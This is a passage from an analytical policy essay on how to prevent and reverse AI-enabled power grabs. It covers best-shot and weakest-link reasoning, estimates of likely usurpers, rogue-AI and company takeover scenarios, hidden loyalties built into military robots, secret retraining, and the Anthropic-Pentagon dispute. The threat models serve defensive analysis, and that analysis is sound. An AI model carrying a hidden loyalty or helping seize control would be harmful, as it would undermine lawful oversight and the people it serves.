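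Prevention resembles the flood wall. If four AI companies guard their models carefully but a fifth lets its chief executive retrain models unobserved, the other four companies' precautions do little to stop a plot at the fifth. Suppose safeguards cut the chance of a seizure by each of four actors in the earlier five-actor example from 4 to 1 per cent. The overall chance of a seizure falls from 18 to about 8 per cent, and about half of the remaining danger comes from the one unrestrained actor. Halving that actor's chance would now help about as much as halving the chances of all four others.

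Having many potential usurpers favours reversal capacity. Prevention has to work against every one of them, while one allied country with AI as strong as the usurper's might be enough to remove whichever one succeeded.

The comparison has limits. A company whose models are years out of date could not stage a coup, however careless it was. Strong actors can also make up for weak ones, as when one company's AI discovers that another's is hacking the army. Reversal follows the best-shot rule only if one opponent can reverse the seizure alone. A general strike needs a large share of the workforce. An ally with excellent AI may still need local officers to recognise that power has been seized and a lawful government to restore, and the attempt could fail if either is missing.

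People also respond differently to the two rules. Hirshleifer showed that communities fall less far short of what they need under the weakest-link rule, and further short under the best-shot rule, than in the usual case where contributions add up. A household with the lowest section of wall knows that neglecting it would waste everybody's work, including its own. A laboratory that expects another to find the vaccine has a good reason to save its money. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, found the expected pattern in experiments, with the most free riding under the best-shot rule and the least under the weakest-link rule.

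A country may therefore have many allies that could build the means to reverse a power grab there, but none that does. Suppose this capacity would be worth 10 to each of several allied countries and would cost 6 to build. A country without allies would build it. If there were two countries, each would prefer the other to pay. If they cannot make an agreement, and each builds just often enough that the other can't gain by changing its plans, there is a 36 per cent chance that neither builds. With five countries, each builds only 12 per cent of the time, and the chance that none does rises to 53 per cent. A treaty that named one country to build the capacity and shared the cost would avoid the problem.

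The more encouraging result for weakest links assumes that everyone wants the defenses to hold. AI companies have that incentive when the threat is a foreign hacker. But a chief executive planning a coup would want a gap in the company's defenses, so somebody outside the company has to inspect them.

### The likeliest usurpers

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), a pseudonymous post that also appeared in Forethought's newsletter, estimates how likely the main routes are. It gives a chance of about 23 per cent that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and that people solve the alignment problem. Someone who gave the first assumption an 80 per cent chance and the second 50 per cent would reduce the figure to about 9 per cent, before adding any risk from futures in which either assumption fails.

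These estimates have wide ranges and combine gut feeling with a simple model whose inputs are also gut feelings. They also measure something narrower than the chance that someone seizes power. A general who took over one country and fell a year later would not count, so the 23 per cent already excludes some power grabs that people reverse.

The ranking of the routes is probably more informative than the total. Most of the risk involves a head of government. The two largest routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI, and a democratic head of government who teams up with a leading AI company. The routes through a company leader add up to about 8 per cent. nonplus rates them lower mainly because a company's own government can see that the company is becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it.

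This obstacle could weaken if AI improves very quickly. In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Cotra (2026) expects countries to rely increasingly on AI to protect them from other AI, for example by finding security flaws before attackers do or by policing the skies for drones. The top companies are now only a few months apart, but if AI greatly accelerates AI research, those few months would become a much larger gap in ability. At ten times the ordinary pace, a three-month lead equals two and a half years of ordinary progress. Public institutions and rival AI systems might then be unable to defend against the leader's AI, and the police and the army would depend entirely on the company they needed to restrain.

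A company in this position could sell the government secretly loyal AI. Or it could keep its best AI to itself and, Cotra thinks, quickly develop weapons that threatened even the US military. Under the best-shot rule, this is the worst case for reversal, because a country might still have five AI companies but none that could compete with the usurper.

Linch, a reader who replied to Cotra's essay, thought the government was much more likely to partly or fully nationalise the AI companies. The executive branch would then have great control over the strongest AI's goals, which again makes the head of government the main concern. Cotra and nonplus disagree less than they seem to. In a slow takeoff, the government has time to notice a company's growing power and act, but in a fast one it may notice and no longer have the means to act.

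Even a large lead in software might not give someone control of an army. Steckler (2026), in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, argues that AI agents would find it much harder to seize military force than many people suggest. Steckler writes about rogue AI, but a company leader would face many of the same obstacles. An attacker would have to take over the weapons the army already has, build new ones, or persuade or threaten the army into standing down.

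The US military has more than two million troops and about 750 bases abroad. People operate most of its equipment, which is generally locked up and offline. Steckler once commanded a unit with about $400 million worth of attack helicopters, reconnaissance drones and other equipment, and thinks AI agents could have disabled almost none of it, even if they had controlled the whole internet and the power grid. Most drones in use today have pilots, and people have to switch them on or launch them. Armies also replace old equipment slowly. Some US cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, and the systems that controlled American nuclear weapons used eight-inch floppy disks until 2019.

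Steckler argues that a takeover is unlikely because many improbable things would have to happen together. This reasoning is weaker if one event could cause several of them. For example, a major war could lead an army to buy autonomous weapons, connect them to a network and skip the tests, all in the same year.

The obstacles are also much lower for a president, who already commands the helicopter crews and only needs enough of them to obey. This difference supports nonplus's judgement that company leaders are less dangerous than heads of government. As long as people fly the helicopters, an opposition can also try to reverse a seizure by winning the crews over.

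### When foreign rivals remain a check

Other countries can put pressure on a usurper whom nobody at home dares to resist. 80,000 Hours notes that no country accounts for more than a quarter of world output. Anyone who seized a state today would therefore face outsiders with at least three-quarters of the world's economy.

A usurper who seized the country that leads in AI might soon outmatch every outside rival. Rivals can check the usurper if their own AI is close behind, they don't depend on the usurper's country for chips or models, and takeoff is slow enough that a lead of a few months gives only a small advantage.

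Even strong rival states may be unable to do more than contain a usurper. Whoever takes over a nuclear-armed state can threaten invaders, and North Korea's ruling family has kept power since 1948 despite having much richer enemies. Foreign governments could still recognise a government in exile, shelter engineers who flee, or refuse to sell the regime chips. These measures might stop the regime from dominating other countries without removing it. In the expected-loss formula, they would then reduce *P*, the loss from permanent rule, more than they raised *r*, the chance of reversal.

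A foreign government also has its own interests. It may prefer a friendly dictator to a restored parliament, or be content to see a competitor in chaos. Allies that have promised in advance to recognise only the lawful government are more useful than rivals that happen to be hostile.

Keeping the democracies as a group ahead in AI makes an autocracy less likely to overtake them, but this aim can conflict with being able to reverse a power grab in one of them. If one democracy gets far ahead of all the others, foreign governments can do little about a president who seizes power there. Several democracies with strong AI of their own would address both problems, although any of their leaders might be tempted to seize power.

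### Fewer holders of strong AI, or more

The same tradeoff arises within a country. Inspectors can watch one AI project more closely than ten, but if the leader of that project seizes power, nobody else has comparable AI.

Suppose any holder of strong AI might seize power, and each of the others would then have an independent 10 per cent chance of removing it. The table shows the chance of a seizure that nobody reverses. In one column, each holder has a 4 per cent chance of seizing power, however many others there are. In the other, holders obstruct one another, so each holder's chance is 20 per cent divided by the number of holders.

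| Holders of strong AI | Each has a 4% chance | Each has 20% ÷ number of holders |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 20% |
| 2 | 7% | 17% |
| 5 | 12% | 12% |
| 10 | 13% | 7% |

A country is safest with one holder if each new holder simply adds a risk, but with many if new holders mostly make it harder for the existing ones to succeed. Which assumption is more realistic depends on the kind of grab. A company needs only a contract to hide a loyalty in the army's drones, so an extra supplier adds a risk. Outclassing every other AI system in the country requires a large lead, which is harder to get with an extra competitor. Forethought's view that a single leading project makes a coup more likely fits the second assumption better.

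If auditors could concentrate on a single holder and cut its chance of seizing power from 20 to 10 per cent, one holder would be slightly safer than five. But if the lone holder is a national project, the auditors probably work for the same government, and a president who wanted to misuse the project could overrule them.

Adding competitors has drawbacks that the table doesn't include. Cotra considers keeping several AI companies at the same level, but notes that a tighter race would leave them less time to make sure their AI is aligned and under control. Keeping them level would also be difficult, since a government can hardly order the second-best company to catch up.

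### Powers that can be turned around

nonplus's figures give a rough idea of what is at stake when a law gives ministers power over AI companies. Such a law is aimed at about 8 of the 23 percentage points. If it halved the company routes, it would save four points. It would lose them again if, by strengthening heads of government, it made the other routes, which account for about 15 points, roughly 27 per cent more likely.

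Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has a similar worry that a single government could abuse AI, according to The News International's report on an interview with him, *Dario Amodei reveals who he would trust with control over AI* (2026). He would be open to oversight by the right coalition of democratically elected governments. Amodei has an interest in the outcome because his company would be among those supervised, but his position follows from the argument about numbers, since no single head of government could use the coalition's powers alone. A country could get some of the same protection by dividing the powers at home, for instance by letting a legislative committee inspect companies while only a court could order them to stop.

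The means of removing a usurper create a similar problem. Suppose that any one of five independent bodies can disable the army's robots, and that each has a 10 per cent chance of doing so successfully after a real seizure. The chance of reversal is then 41 per cent. But if each body also has a 1 per cent chance of using this power against a lawful government, the chance that at least one does so is nearly 5 per cent. The best-shot rule makes many opponents useful after a coup, but it also exposes a lawful government to misuse of the power by any one of them.

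If two of the five bodies had to act together, the chance of misuse would drop from about 5 per cent to 0.1 per cent, but the chance of reversal would also drop, from 41 to 8 per cent. These figures overstate the drop in reversal if the bodies would respond to the same evidence. All five might be convinced by tanks outside parliament, but probably not by one faction's false accusation. Requiring two bodies to agree is therefore a better trade-off for open seizures than for ambiguous ones.

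### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 Anthropic and the US Department of Defense (also called the Department of War) fought over whether a supplier could limit how the military used its AI. Stead and Hobbs call the dispute a "warning shot" for the risks of concentrated power. It offers lessons about those risks even if neither side was planning a coup.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the dispute based on the appeals court's opinion. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited using its Claude models for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January, Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February, Hegseth met Amodei and gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

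On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply chain risk, which let the department exclude Anthropic under a 2018 law on procurement security. Three days later the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove the company's products as soon as practical and within 180 days.

Anthropic's terms worked as a preventive safeguard because a supplier's refusal makes it harder for a president to get AI for watching opponents or replacing soldiers. In its later court filing, Anthropic argued that upholding the Pentagon's label would give the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without any evidence that they were hostile, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* describes the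 company's warning that the Pentagon could punish US firms for refusing its demands.

The government argued that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk, and the court's majority agreed, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. This argument has force whatever one thinks of the two prohibitions. If an army relies on a model that its maker can change or withhold, a company that nobody elected has partial control over that army. The company with divided loyalties that Cotra describes would have the same kind of power, and could use it for something much worse than refusing a contract.

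Courts have disagreed about the two designations Anthropic challenged, which the government had made under different laws. In August, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, a federal court in California found one to be unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other, with Judge Henderson dissenting. Judges Katsas and Rao held that the department had "ample support" for its view that keeping Claude in its systems was a security risk of the kind the law covers.

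On 13 October Anthropic asked the appeals court to reconsider, with all its judges if necessary. It argued, among other things, that the secretary had not given it the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November. On 20 November Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

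The dispute shows how slowly courts can settle who controls military AI. Anthropic received its notice on 4 March, and the appeals ruling came almost seven months later, about three weeks after the original 180-day deadline for removing its products. If a usurper could become entrenched within three months, a court challenge this slow would come far too late.

A supplier's refusal is also a weak check when the government can buy elsewhere. Suppose five companies could each supply an AI system for mass surveillance, and each has an independent 30 per cent chance of refusing. All five would refuse only about one time in 400. If the government punishes the first company that refuses, the others become less likely to refuse. Having several suppliers protects an army against disloyal companies, but it also makes it easier for a president to find an obedient one.

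A law could apply the same limits to every supplier. If the companies' contracts allowed "any lawful use", a legislative ban on the mass surveillance of citizens would restrict them all, and no chief executive would have to decide alone. But a president who controlled the legislature could repeal the ban, so the terms in a company's own contracts would still be useful as a second obstacle.

It also matters whether a supplier can only refuse before the sale or can also interfere afterwards. If a company openly lists forbidden uses, the army has time to find another supplier, but the ability to secretly alter a model in the middle of a war is a power no lawful government should accept a company having. The army could keep its own copy of an approved model and check its digital fingerprint before each use, so that neither the company nor a single official could change it unnoticed. This would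 address much of the worry about hidden influence, but the two sides would still disagree about the prohibitions themselves.

### Measures that serve both aims

Some measures make a seizure of power less likely and also leave opponents better equipped if it happens. For example, if an army buys AI from several companies and one of them attempts a coup, the lawful government could still have the others' systems. How much this helps depends on what those systems would do. Suppose five companies each supply a fifth of the army's robots, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of having built a hidden loyalty into them. If a fifth of the robots could seize power while the rest stood aside, the chance that hidden loyalties would make a coup possible would rise from 5 per cent with one supplier to about 23 per cent with five. If a plotter needed robots from at least three of the five suppliers,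 the chance would be about 0.1 per cent.

An army with several suppliers should therefore make sure that the remaining robots would resist a coup rather than shut down during a constitutional crisis. This is demanding because the robots would need a trustworthy way to learn who the lawful commander was. A signed order from a court that all the suppliers had agreed to recognise might provide one.

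Sharing advanced AI with legislatures and courts can help both to prevent a power grab and to reverse one. Before a power grab, a legislature's staff could use the AI to examine a suspicious military contract. Afterwards, they could use it to find weaknesses in the usurper's systems or to organise people still loyal to the legitimate government. But if the legislature reached the AI through the developer's servers, the developer or the president could cut off access on the first day. To keep its access, the legislature would need its own computers, its own copy of the model and people who had practised using them.

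Cotra proposes requiring AI companies to sell outsiders any model they use internally. This would let researchers test models a company might otherwise hide, and would give potential opponents AI as good as the company's own. The rule would help an opponent less if it could afford only a few copies while the company ran millions, and it would make dangerous abilities available to more potential usurpers. Cotra also wants companies to train models to obey the law instead of the company, with internal controls against secret retraining. A third party would have to check that companies complied with both rules.

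Protecting whistleblowers also serves both aims, because the same person can warn of a plot beforehand and help people recognise a hidden seizure afterwards. Suppose legal protection and a safe way to report raise the chance that each accomplice speaks up from 2 to 5 per cent. The chance that a plot needing ten people stays secret would then fall from 82 to 60 per cent, while for a plot needing three people it would fall only from 94 to 86 per cent. Protection therefore helps much more if AI companies still have to involve people in training their models, for example through a rule that at least ten employees must review every major training run.

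Whistleblowers also need someone to tell. A domestic law that protects them may be worthless once a usurper controls the courts, but an allied country could still honour a promise of asylum, and journalists there could publish what the whistleblowers knew.
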